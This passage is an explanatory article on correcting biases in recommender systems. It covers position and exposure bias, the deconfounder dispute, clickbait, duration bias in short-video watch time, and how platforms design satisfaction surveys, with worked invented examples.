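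The team also tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks and seven days of swaps. They merged the results of two rankers into one list and counted which ranker's results attracted more clicks. The weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on raw clicks, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Merging puts both rankers' results in similar positions, so position bias is unlikely to explain the wins. The test also relied on clicks, so it does not show whether users found the articles more useful.

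### Items that users never saw

Weighting by position helps only with items that appeared in the list, and most of a large catalogue never appears. Users react only to items the system showed them or that they looked for themselves, and the resulting selection bias is called exposure bias.

Schnabel and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of film fans. Horror lovers give every horror film five stars and every romance one star. Romance lovers do the opposite, and both groups give dramas three stars. As an invented example, suppose the groups are the same size and there are ten films of each genre. Each fan rates 50% of the films she loves, 20% of the dramas and 10% of the films she hates. On average, she leaves five five-star ratings, two three-star ratings and a single one-star rating.

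A platform then compares two flawed predictors. The first predicts that every viewer will give five stars to every horror film and every romance, so it would recommend romances to horror lovers. The second distinguishes the two groups of viewers, but its predictions are too moderate, with four stars for films a viewer loves and two for films they hate. Both predict the ratings of dramas correctly.

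| Average error, in stars | Five stars for everyone | Cautious but personal |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 films (the truth) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Visible ratings only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weighted by how often people rate each film | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Weighted by this fan's chance of rating this film | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The first predictor looks better on the visible ratings because it makes all its mistakes on films that fans rarely rate. Correcting for each film's popularity doesn't help, since horror films and romances each get ratings from 30% of all fans. The weights have to reflect the chance that a particular fan rates a particular film.

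Schnabel and colleagues estimate the chance that a user will rate an item in two ways. The first requires some users to rate items picked at random. Suppose that the average user has rated 5% of all films, and that five stars make up 40% of the ratings users volunteer but only 10% of those they give to random films. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user rates a film she would give five stars is 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 20%. The second method needs no random ratings. It uses recorded facts, such as the user's age and the type of item, to predict whether she will rate it. This can fail if something unrecorded affects both whether she rates an item and how much she likes it, as when a friend who knows her taste recommends a film.

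They used these weights to train a matrix factorisation model, a standard method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to predict a rating. The only change was to multiply each rating's error by its inverse propensity weight. In one test, they trained the model on over 300,000 ratings that Yahoo users had given to songs they chose themselves, and tested it on ratings of random songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In another test, 290 paid participants shopped for a coat in a mock online store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting cut the error only from 1.202 to 1.093.

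Random ratings probably explain much of the large gain on the Yahoo data. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities using 5% of the random test ratings, or about 2,700, which they set aside and the unweighted model did not use. For the coat data, they estimated propensities from recorded facts about the shoppers and coats. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) later applied the weighting method to the Yahoo data with propensities from a fixed formula, and the error fell only from 1.963 to 1.893. A few thousand random ratings may therefore help a platform more than a cleverer way of weighting the ratings it already has.

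### Inferring a hidden cause from what people watched

Wang and colleagues designed a two-stage correction to work without random ratings or recorded facts about users. They reasoned that a hidden cause usually affects many items at once. For example, where someone lives may influence both which films she comes across and which she likes, and it will leave traces throughout her viewing history.

The first stage models exposure using only the record of who watched what, without the ratings. It gives each user u a list of numbers πᵤ and each film i a list λᵢ, and takes their dot product to get the expected exposure âᵤᵢ = πᵤ · λᵢ. This estimates how likely the user was to come across the film, based on the viewing of everyone in the data, and serves as a substitute for the hidden confounder.

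The second stage predicts ratings with the substitute as an extra term:

predicted rating = θᵤ · βᵢ + γᵤ × âᵤᵢ

The lists θᵤ and βᵢ describe the user's taste and the film's attributes, as in ordinary matrix factorisation. The number γᵤ describes how this user's ratings vary with expected exposure. If that term accounts for the influence of the hidden cause, θᵤ and βᵢ describe only taste.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a woman who lives in an area where foreign-language films are hard to find. She watches mostly westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas. An ordinary recommender would concentrate on westerns. The exposure model estimates that she was unlikely to come across Korean dramas, so the system gives more weight to her having liked both and recommends more Korean dramas.

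The measured benefits are modest. In the 2018 preprint, the method raised the quality of rankings on Yahoo's random songs from 0.772 to 0.819, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. In the conference version, *Causal Inference for Recommender Systems*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) report a rise from 0.811 to 0.815 for the same kind of model. The gain shrank mostly because the ordinary model scored higher than it had in the preprint. They write that their method also outperforms ordinary factorisation for new users, but it did worse in four of the twelve comparisons in their table, which gives no margins of error.

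### The dispute over the substitute

The theory behind the method comes from *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), by Yixin Wang and David Blei. They argue that if a model of exposure explains every correlation between the films people watch, it has captured every cause that affects several films at once.

The statisticians Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) disputed this in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, pointing out that a model that explains how exposures relate to one another may not explain how they relate to ratings. In one of their counterexamples, applied here to two films, a quarter of people watch both, a quarter watch neither, a quarter watch only the first and a quarter watch only the second. The people who watch exactly one film are those who would give high ratings. Watching one film is then uncorrelated with watching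 the other, so there is no correlation for the exposure model to capture, even though the combination of films a person watched predicts her ratings perfectly.

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, restated their assumptions and replied that the counterexamples violate them. One assumption is that a person's viewing history exactly determines the substitute's value. They expect this to be nearly true when there are many films and only a few hidden traits.

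The statistician Alexander D'Amour identified a problem with this assumption, and *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it. To separate the effect of a viewing history from the effect of a hidden trait, an analyst needs people who share the history but differ in the trait, and no such people exist if the history determines the trait.

If users' exposure history doesn't determine their hidden trait, the data may fit very different answers. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, corrected here for a misprint. Half of all users have a hidden trait, but only 10% of those with a certain exposure history do. Of the users with that history, 60% like an item. The platform wants to know what share of all users would like the item if they all had that history.

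- If none of the users with the trait like the item, 60 of the other 90 in every hundred must like it. Across all users, the share is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 60/90 = 33%.
- If all of the users with the trait like it, 50 of the other 90 must. The share is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 50/90 = 78%.

Both cases produce the same records, so collecting more would not show which one is true. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a recorded variable that depends on the hidden trait, such as the prices of recent purchases if the trait is wealth, and prove that this can determine the answer under certain conditions. To use this method, a platform needs a good proxy for a trait it may not have thought of.

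The defence of the deconfounded recommender is that it makes estimates for one film at a time. The rest of a person's history can reveal the trait, and people who share the trait can still differ in whether they watched that film. Wang and colleagues rely on a theorem for such cases. In an update to their paper, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the restated assumptions remove the confounding, but argued that under those assumptions the theorem's proof refers to combinations of history and trait that cannot occur. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, welcomed the approach but concluded that it needs further restrictions, which may severely limit where it applies.

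Even if the theorem holds, recommender data fit its assumptions poorly. It assumes that no unrecorded cause affects just one item, but a friend's recommendation of a single film would be such a cause. Wang and Blei (2019), in a reply to critics also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, advise against using the method where one exposure causes another. This happens in recommenders, where someone who watches a western is then shown more westerns.

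### Netflix's use of recorded probabilities

A platform can avoid guessing about hidden causes if it chooses some items partly at random and records the probability of each choice (its propensity). *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Netflix has built over several years. The system's main purpose is to help content creators and model developers understand why an item did well or badly. For example, a good title can get few clicks just because a new model places it badly.

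For each item, Guo and colleagues estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed the item and the recommender showed the next-best one instead. Suppose the recommender would normally pick title A for a user, with title B second, but in some sessions its random element picks B. Guo and colleagues weight those sessions suitably and use them to estimate engagement without A. To allow for position bias, they make the comparison separately for each place on the screen and then combine the results.

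Netflix's home page consists of rows of titles, and editors put together many of these rows. Guo and colleagues value each editor-made row by multiplying the extra engagement it brings when it is eligible to appear by the share of sessions in which it is eligible. With invented numbers, a niche row that adds five minutes of viewing in 10% of sessions is worth 0.5 minutes per session, while a broad row that adds one minute in 80% of sessions is worth 0.8 minutes. Keeping the two quantities separate lets an editor see that the niche row adds more viewing for the people it suits.

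The team checked the estimates against eleven live experiments in which Netflix had removed rows and measured the loss of engagement. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.82). Eleven experiments is a small sample, but few corrections of this kind have been tested against live experiments at all. The system has also helped engineers find faults. When one title's score suddenly dropped while those of similar titles stayed fairly stable, they discovered that the model was misattributing the title's positive labels.

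A drawback of randomisation is that some users see items the system would not have ranked first. The estimates are also noisy for items the system rarely picks, so the team limits the weights and requires at least 100 observations for each row.

Guo and colleagues say they aim to separate content quality from the behaviour of the model. In practice, "quality" means the engagement an item brings, which can be a click or a longer-term outcome such as retention. The live experiments also measured engagement, so the close agreement is not evidence that the highest-scoring rows satisfy people most.

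### Clickbait

A correct estimate of click probability can make a ranking worse when an item is clickbait. Suppose that item B in the first example owes its clicks to a misleading headline. Of every 100 users who examine B, 30 click and 6 are glad they did. Of every 100 who examine A, 20 click and 16 are glad. Correcting for position moves B above A, since people who see both headlines are more likely to click on B's. A ranked first on raw click rates only because position bias happened to favour the better item.

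Joachims and colleagues allow for mistaken clicks, but their proof doesn't cover clickbait. It assumes that every irrelevant item is equally likely to attract a mistaken click, whereas a clickbait headline raises that chance for its own item. Randomising what users see doesn't help either, because the headline appears with the item wherever it is shown.

In *Clicks Can Be Cheating* (2021), Wenjie Wang, Fuli Feng and colleagues separate what a user can see before clicking, such as the title and cover image, from the content behind it. Their model first predicts the chance of a click in the usual way. It then predicts what the chance would be if the item consisted only of its title and cover, and uses this second prediction to reduce the first. An item that attracts clicks mainly through its title and cover therefore drops in the ranking. Wang and colleagues report that this improved users'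 satisfaction after the click.

Clicks due to packaging alone are often deserved, because an accurate headline helps people decide whether to read the article, and a good one may attract many clicks from people who go on to enjoy it. The adjustment assumes that such clicks are undeserved. A platform needs evidence of what happened after the click to distinguish accurate headlines from misleading ones.

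## Correcting watch time for the length of the video

Apps such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts show one video at a time and start it automatically, so they can learn little about satisfaction from list positions or clicks. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes click rates as a misleading guide to satisfaction on such apps. The platforms instead rely heavily on watch time, which they can record for every view. But watch time depends on the video's length as well as on how much the user liked it. Researchers call the dependence on length "duration bias".

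### Why seconds and completion rates both mislead

A viewer can't watch a 20-second clip for more than 20 seconds without replaying it, but can easily watch a mediocre four-minute video for a minute. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, 2022) examined more than 20 billion views on the Chinese app Kuaishou and found that watch time rises with video length. Over 11 months, while the platform optimised for watch time, its feed shifted towards longer videos.

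The completion rate, which is watch time divided by length, favours short videos as a correction, though it is an obvious one, because finishing a short clip takes little commitment. Three invented views show the problem. For each view, the last column gives the share of views of similarly long videos that lasted no longer than it did.

| View | Seconds watched | Completion rate | Rank among videos of similar length |
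|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second clip | 18 | 90% | 90th percentile |
| Four-minute video, first viewer | 60 | 25% | 55th percentile |
| Four-minute video, second viewer | 150 | 63% | 92nd percentile |

The clip comes last by seconds watched, although its viewer stayed longer than most people do with such clips. It comes first by completion rate, ahead of the 150-second view of a four-minute video. The rank puts the clip well above the 60-second view and slightly below the 150-second one.

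### The quantile method

Zhan and colleagues developed a correction based on these ranks, starting from a causal graph:

```
              length
             /      \
            v        v
   video shown ---> watch time <--- user
```

Length is a confounder here because it affects both which videos the system shows and how long people watch them. Zhan and colleagues want to remove the arrow from length to the video shown, which represents the recommender's unfair preference for long videos. They keep the arrow from length to watch time, since people really do spend longer on longer videos. The usual adjustment for a confounder would average the predicted watch time over all lengths, weighting each by how common it is. A given video has only one length, however, so in practice they use a prediction for the video's own length group. The method has four steps:

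1. Sort all past views by the length of the video and cut them into groups of equal size, for example 30.
2. Within each group, replace each watch time with its rank, from 0 to 1.
3. Train a single model to predict the rank from what is known about the user and the video, including its length.
4. For a new video, predict the rank and look up how many seconds it corresponds to in that video's group.

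A separate model for each group would also work but would make the system too large. If a single model were trained on raw seconds, long views would affect it most because their errors are largest. Ranks have the same scale in every group, which avoids both problems.

Suppose the model predicts the first two views in the table correctly. The clip gets 0.90 and the four-minute video gets 0.55, so the clip comes first if the platform orders videos by rank. But step 4 turns these predictions back into 18 and 60 seconds, and Kuaishou ordered videos by seconds, so the longer video would still have come first. The deployed method predicted watch time more accurately, but the goal was still to maximise it.

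Zhan and colleagues tested the method offline on 1.3 billion views. A model that predicted watch time in seconds directly put 68.4% of pairs of views in the right order. Predicting ranks without splitting by length raised this to 70.8%, and splitting into 30 groups raised it to about 71.5%, so most of the improvement in ordering came from using ranks. Splitting mattered more for how accurately the method predicted seconds. With ranks alone, the average error was 29% higher than the direct model's, but with 30 groups it was 6% lower. Using more than 30 groups made the results worse, because each group had fewer views for calculating ranks.

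In a 24-hour live test on Kuaishou, with 5% of users on each version, the method raised total watch time by 0.746% compared with predicting seconds directly. Zhan and colleagues say a typical improvement on Kuaishou is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test provides no evidence that people liked the videos more.

### How long the user would have gone on

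Ranks are less informative when many people finish a video, because everyone who watches a 20-second clip to the end gets the same rank, whether they wanted more or were glad it ended. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) therefore try to estimate each user's counterfactual watch time, which is how long the user would have watched if the video had been long enough. The logged watch time is the shorter of this and the video's length.

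They point to two patterns in data from Kuaishou and WeChat. People replay short videos more often than long ones, as if the video had ended too soon. Among videos of the same length, watch times cluster near zero and at the full length, as one would expect if many people who reached the end would have kept watching.

To turn time into interest, Zhao and colleagues assume that each further second of a video is worth less to the user than the last, while the cost of her time stays the same. If the value of a second after t seconds is a/(t + 1), where a measures her initial interest, and each second costs c, she stops when the two are equal:

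a/(t + 1) = c, so t = a/c − 1

With c = 0.1, three users with a = 1, 2.1 and 4 would stop after 9, 20 and 39 seconds. On a 20-second clip, the log records 9, 20 and 20 seconds, so the second and third users look the same.

When a user stops a video early, training pushes the model's predicted interest towards the level that her stopping time implies. When she reaches the end, training penalises the model heavily for predicting that she would have stopped sooner, but hardly at all for predicting that she would have kept watching. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study in much the same way. Nobody observed how much longer she would have watched, so how far the prediction extends beyond the end depends on patterns in other views. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that raising predictions for completed videos cannot measure interest precisely.

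They also assume that people stop watching when stopping is best for them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulsive user keeps watching after she stops benefiting, and the estimate would count her extra minutes as interest.

On KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, the new method ordered about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 68–69% for predicting seconds directly and 65% for the quantile method. In a later comparison by ByteDance researchers, also on KuaiRand, the quantile method scored about 69%, so how well it does depends on who implements it.

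Zhao and colleagues also report better rankings by "interest", but they had to define interest using watch time. They counted a user as interested if she watched for longer than 70% of all views lasted, or if she finished a video shorter than that threshold. This label treats all completed short videos alike, which is the practice they criticise. In a one-week live test on a commercial platform with tens of millions of daily users, average watch time rose by 2.9% and the number of valid views by 2.5%. They give no margins of error and did not ask users whether they were more satisfied.

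### Newer methods

Since then, some researchers have tried to predict more accurately how many seconds people watch, and others have tried to extract a signal of preference. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *DADF*, at Kuaishou. They keep the existing model and multiply its prediction by a correction factor, using length only to sort videos into groups that need different corrections. They say they are not estimating interest independent of length. In three live tests, time spent per device rose by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199%, and Kuaishou now uses the correction for all its traffic.

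In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance rank each watch time against everyone else's views of the same video, to account for its length and popularity, and against the same user's views of similarly long videos, to account for the user's habits. They convert the two ranks to positions on a bell curve, add them, divide by √2 and convert the result back to a percentile. A view at the 84th percentile for the video and the 50th for the user has positions 1 and 0, which combine to 0.71, or the 76th percentile. In live tests, the combined score raised watch time by 0.32% and users' active days by 0.03%, and users skipped fewer videos.

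*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for YouTube Shorts that uses likes, dislikes, skips and survey answers as well as watch time. One part of the model predicts each of these signals from the video's length, the session and the user's general habits. A second part uses everything known about the user and the video to predict what the first part cannot. The model adds the outputs of the two parts as log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p.

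For example, suppose the first part gives a short clip a 70% chance of completion and a three-minute video a 10% chance, and the full model raises these to 80% and 20%. The second part then contributes 0.54 for the clip and 0.81 for the longer video. This suggests a stronger preference for the longer video, although the user is much less likely to finish it.

The second part summarises preference in three scores: how much the user consumes, how readily she responds and whether her response is positive. The consumption score, which corrects watch time for video length, stayed roughly flat across lengths, as intended. But it was also nearly the same for liked and disliked videos, which differed mainly in the score for whether the response was positive.

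The system ranks videos by consumption and positive response together. In a 14-day live test, it raised YouTube's main "viewer enjoyment" metric by 2.67%, though Chang and colleagues do not explain how YouTube calculates this metric. The system replaced an entire earlier model, so the correction for length may account for only part of the gain. Its predictions were better than the earlier model's for videos over a minute long, but worse for shorter ones. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the new system captures genuine preference better, but it could also mean that the system discards useful information about short videos.

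### When length is part of the value

A platform that ranks videos by watch time with the effect of length removed assumes that length affects how long people watch but not how much they benefit. This is often false. A four-minute guide to fixing a tap may be better than a 20-second one because it has room for every step. The causal graph then needs another arrow, from length to value, but comparing videos only with others of similar length removes that effect from the score too. The average rank in every length group is 0.5, so long videos can't score higher on average than short ones.

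Comparing each view only with other views of the same video removes even more information, because every video then has an average rank of 0.5, whether it is excellent or dull, and only differences between its viewers remain. Comparing each view with the same user's other views restores some of the difference in quality between videos, which is a good reason to combine the two comparisons, as Liu and colleagues do.

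In the data from Kuaishou and WeChat, users who finished a video were more likely to like or forward it if it was long. Zhao and colleagues say this is because finishing a short clip reveals less interest. Other possible explanations are that longer videos are more valuable, or that only the keenest viewers finish them. Experiments could distinguish between these explanations, but the logs cannot.

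The cleanest test of whether length itself has value would be to make a short and a long edit of the same material, show each user one at random, and ask whether it was worth her time. If the long edits get better answers, length has value for that kind of video. A cheaper test would show videos of all lengths at random and survey people whose watch times had the same rank. If viewers at the 90th percentile rate long videos 4.4 out of 5 on average and short ones 3.8, equal ranks do not reflect equal satisfaction. A platform could also give some users a feed that removes the effect of length and others a feed that keeps it, then compare their satisfaction and retention after several months. The answer probably differs between tutorials and jokes, so each test would need to cover several kinds of video.

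None of the live tests described above measured whether satisfaction varied with video length. Until a platform tests this, using the corrected score as one input to the ranking would be safer than replacing the original score with it.

### Time spent on videos people did not want

Some watch time would be a burden to the user even if video length had no effect on it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, studied two states that engagement signals tend to record as interest. Users hesitate when they are unsure whether an item is worth pursuing, and they tolerate an item when they continue with it after realising they don't want it.

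The team, from Nanyang Technological University, Alibaba and the University of Washington, ran two surveys through a Chinese community for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The sample was unusually technical, and the questions described the bad experience and asked for a yes or no, which may have encouraged agreement. People are also poor judges of whether they will quit an app.

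The team then looked for tolerance in logs from Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao. On Taobao, they counted clicks that led to no purchase and no saved item. Users with more of these clicks in one week were more likely to click on fewer items the next week. This pattern would appear even if tolerance did no harm, because someone who is unusually active one week makes more clicks of every kind and will probably make fewer the week after.

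For videos, they counted a view as tolerance if the user watched a smaller share of the video than she usually does. This brings back duration bias. If the first viewer of the four-minute video in the table usually watches 40% of a video, her 25% counts as tolerance, even though she watched for longer than most people do with videos of that length. Comparing the view with her own views of similarly long videos would avoid the problem.

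The live experiment ran on a Chinese streaming platform that had trained its ranking model to treat every click as a success. Four groups of 80,000 users each got a changed model for seven days. For two groups, the model treated tolerance as a failure, and next-day retention rose by 0.67% and 0.36%. For the other two, it treated tolerance as a weak success, and retention rose by 0.15% and 0.58%. Time spent fell by between 1.2% and 1.8% in three groups and was flat in the fourth.

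Daily changes in retention ranged from −1.8% to +2.7%, and no group showed a clear gain on its own. The 28 daily figures average about +0.5%, roughly two and a half times their standard error if the days are treated as independent. There is probably a small effect on retention, at least over a week.

A platform that judged the change by watch time would have rejected it. Zou and colleagues suggest that time spent fell because users wasted less of it, which fits with more of them coming back. But the study did not ask these users how satisfied they were, so some of the lost minutes may have been ones they enjoyed.

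## Designing the survey

Logs cannot show whether users had enjoyed or wasted the minutes they stopped spending on the Chinese streaming platform. The platform would have had to ask them, and their answers would have depended on the questions' topic, wording, response scale and timing.

Platforms publish little about their surveys. The 2024 report by Cunningham and colleagues is one of the few wide-ranging accounts. They drafted 20 propositions about ranking, then spent eight hours revising them with 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and an institute. They also searched for public evidence for each one, and much of what they found is in leaked Facebook documents. The propositions on surveys have very uneven support:

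| Proposition | Support |
|---|---|
| Platforms can predict answers about single items and use them in ranking | Five of the seven platforms used such surveys; YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have described doing so |
| Wording changes the answers | Participants' experience and general survey research |
| Answers about items agree with other measures of quality | Several platforms' experience and Facebook documents |
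| Ranking by predicted answers helps retention | Several platforms' experience, no clear public evidence |
| Ranking changes affect the specific experiences people report, such as bullying | Meta documents |
| Ranking changes rarely shift satisfaction with the whole service | Two platforms' experience and several Facebook documents |
| Ranking changes shift wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months | Published experiments and a Facebook survey |

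The platforms reported only that at least one of their survey models was correlated with retention, and that others were not. The abstract therefore overstates the evidence when it presents item surveys as a way to increase retention.

### One item or the whole service

Answers about a single item can be attributed to that item when training a ranking model, whereas an answer about the whole service may follow hundreds of items, with no way to tell which of them caused it. Questions about the whole service can, however, reveal problems that no single item has. For example, a user shown ten cooking videos in a row may find each one good but want only one. A 2023 YouTube questionnaire let people report that their homepage had too many clickbait videos or too few videos from new topics and channels.

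Questions about specific experiences work better than general ones. Meta regularly asked users of Facebook and Instagram whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Automatic classifiers miss some of these problems because the same remark may be a joke from a friend or harassment from a stranger. In one 2020 experiment, the survey showed that recent changes to Instagram had made bullying less severe, though no less common.

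General satisfaction hardly moves when ranking changes. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest changes it has made. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that ranking may still affect wellbeing, because these experiments don't capture effects that come from publishers adapting to the ranking.

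Smaller platforms struggle to use such questions because each experiment requires asking so many people. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of people respond, the platform has to ask about 314,000 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations requires asking 25 times as many, or nearly eight million per group.

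Surveys about individual items respond more to ranking changes than surveys about the whole service. When Facebook began using clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike, its "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%. Questions about the last session fall between the two, and one platform at the workshop recommended them as a compromise. There is little public evidence on whether platforms can use surveys about the whole service to steer ranking towards long-term outcomes such as wellbeing.

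### The question

A platform can ask how satisfied a user was with an item, how well it matched her interests (which Meta asks), whether it was worth her time, or whether it makes her want to come back (known as Retentive Relevance). The same user can answer these questions differently. For example, Maya, who watched a video of car crashes after her late shift, might say that it matched her interests perfectly but was not worth her time.

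Small changes in wording can also change users' answers. Workshop participants had often found that asking users whether a post angers them gets very different answers from asking whether it would anger others. They had also often found that asking users whether they like a post gets very different answers from asking whether they think it is good for the world.

Several platforms tried different wordings until they found one whose answers agreed with a measure of quality they already had. This is a reasonable check that a question measures something, and it can have useful results. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. But it also lets a company choose its conclusion in advance. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company experimenting with wording can find an innocuous question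 that justifies a controversial demotion. They also write that, according to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak evidence that users independently want what the company had already decided to do.

### The scale

Respondents rarely use the whole of a five-point scale. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5, because "worth your time" is a low standard that both fairly good and excellent items meet. YouTube has addressed this by making most of the options positive. In one survey, they were "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

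Many systems then reduce the five points to two. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube describes asking viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counting the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Two invented videos, each with 100 answers, show what this can hide:

| | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star | Average | Four or five stars |
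|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4.30 | 70% |
| Video B | 10 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 3.35 | 75% |

Video B ranks first on the two-point measure, although a quarter of its viewers gave it the lowest rating and few loved it. The average is also flawed because it gives the step from one star to two the same weight as the step from four to five.

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, measured the loss in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Nobody can observe a person's true preference, so they looked at people who had rated the same film twice and calculated how much the first rating R₁ reveals about the second, R₂:

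I(R₁; R₂) = Σ P(r₁, r₂) × log₂ [ P(r₁, r₂) / (P(r₁) P(r₂)) ]

If two ratings have nothing in common except the preference behind them, the information they share is the least that one rating can reveal about that preference. This minimum was 0.42 bits on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale, so it roughly doubled from two points to six but did not increase from six to ten.

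Thumbs take less time per rating than a ten-point scale, but they yield less information per second. Using timings from another experiment, Kluver and colleagues estimated 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale, which implies about 3.9 and 4.3 seconds per rating. But people who remember their first rating and repeat it make a scale look more informative than it is, and the comparison leaves out anyone who would tap a thumb but skip a longer scale. As of 2012, nobody had run an experiment designed to compare scales in this way.

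Cena, Gena and colleagues, in *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems*, review a study by Preston and Colman in which scales with two, three or four points gave the least reliable and least valid answers. By contrast, they also describe a study in which Vaz and colleagues merged five-point ratings into three points and predicted them with a smaller error. Broad likes and dislikes may be more stable than fine grades, but errors also shrink on a shorter scale unless the analyst rescales them. It makes sense to collect five-point ratings because a platform can merge them into two points later, but can't recover them from two-point ratings.

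The layout of a scale also affects answers. In studies reviewed by Cena and colleagues, people lean towards the options on the left, give higher ratings when the bottom of the scale is −4 rather than 1, and choose fewer extremes when there is a midpoint or when every point has a label. Platforms can average out the lean to the left by reversing the order for half of users. Comparing answers from before and after a change of scale is harder. The obvious conversion is linear, so three out of five becomes (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, or halfway up any other scale. But when Cena and colleagues had people rate the same item on different scales, 40% of the ratings were far from the converted values.

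### When to ask

YouTube surveys viewers the day after they watch a video. In the AI Podcast interview *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering who worked on YouTube's recommendations, explained why with an example. He had once flicked through television channels late at night and ended up watching *Under Siege 2*, and if asked the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed. A next-day survey comes closer to measuring what viewers approve of on reflection, whereas a survey during or just after a video measures something closer to enjoyment in the moment.

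Delay also has drawbacks. People forget, particularly if they have watched fifty short clips since. If the question appears when users next open the app, those who do not come back never see it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 sessions were satisfying, and that 90% of satisfied users but only half of dissatisfied users return in time to see the question. The platform then asks 72 satisfied users and 10 dissatisfied ones, and will conclude that 88% of sessions were satisfying even if everybody answers truthfully. An email could reach some of those who left.

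Published research gives little help in deciding how often to survey users. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building a News Recommender* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of POPROX, an academic platform that has emailed its subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press articles every day since January 2025. Surveys are important there because many subscribers read the headlines and click on nothing, so researchers cannot tell from the logs whether they were satisfied.

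To keep the burden small, the team sends subscribers one short survey a week, with a single question per concept taken from an established questionnaire. Four weeks out of five, the survey covers their perceptions and experience and how well the newsletter meets their needs, either over the past week or for one particular newsletter. In the fifth week it covers personal characteristics. Higley and colleagues still report "very low engagement", without giving a rate, and are considering incentives because subscribers are unpaid volunteers. They found plenty of research on raising participation in academic studies, but POPROX resembles a commercial service, and companies keep most of what they know about raising participation private. Short surveys are evidently not enough to get people to answer, and those who do answer may differ from those who don't.

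### Which items to ask about

YouTube surveys people about videos they watched. A platform could instead ask about a random sample of everything it showed them, including what they scrolled past. In this invented example, a feed shows each of two videos 1,000 times, and everyone who is asked "Would you like to see more like this?" would answer.

| | Watched | Watchers who say yes | Scrolled past | Scrollers who would say yes | Yes, among watchers | Yes, among everyone shown it |
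|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche video | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 24% |
| Broad video | 600 | 360 | 400 | 120 | 60% | 48% |

The niche video scores higher in a survey of watchers, but the broad one scores higher in a survey of everyone shown the videos. Both results are valid, with the first describing the experience of people who chose to watch and the second describing how welcome each video was in the feeds where it appeared. A model trained only on watchers' answers has no data on the 800 people who scrolled past the niche video, so it may recommend the video to more people like them. The same problem arises when film fans rate only what they expect to like. The question also has to suit the sample, since people can't say how satisfied they were with a video they did not watch.

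Surveys are useful in large part because the platform can choose at random whom to ask. Clicks and likes come mostly from a small share of users, and some users press buttons such as "see less" far more than others. If the platform samples displays at random, someone who sees 500 posts a day is 25 times as likely to be asked as someone who sees 20. To give every user equal weight, the platform can instead pick a user at random and then one of the posts she saw. It can also ask more often about kinds of content that its models predict badly and give those answers less weight afterwards. Inverse propensity weighting works well for this because the platform set the probability of asking and does not need to estimate it.

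### Answers that people do not repeat

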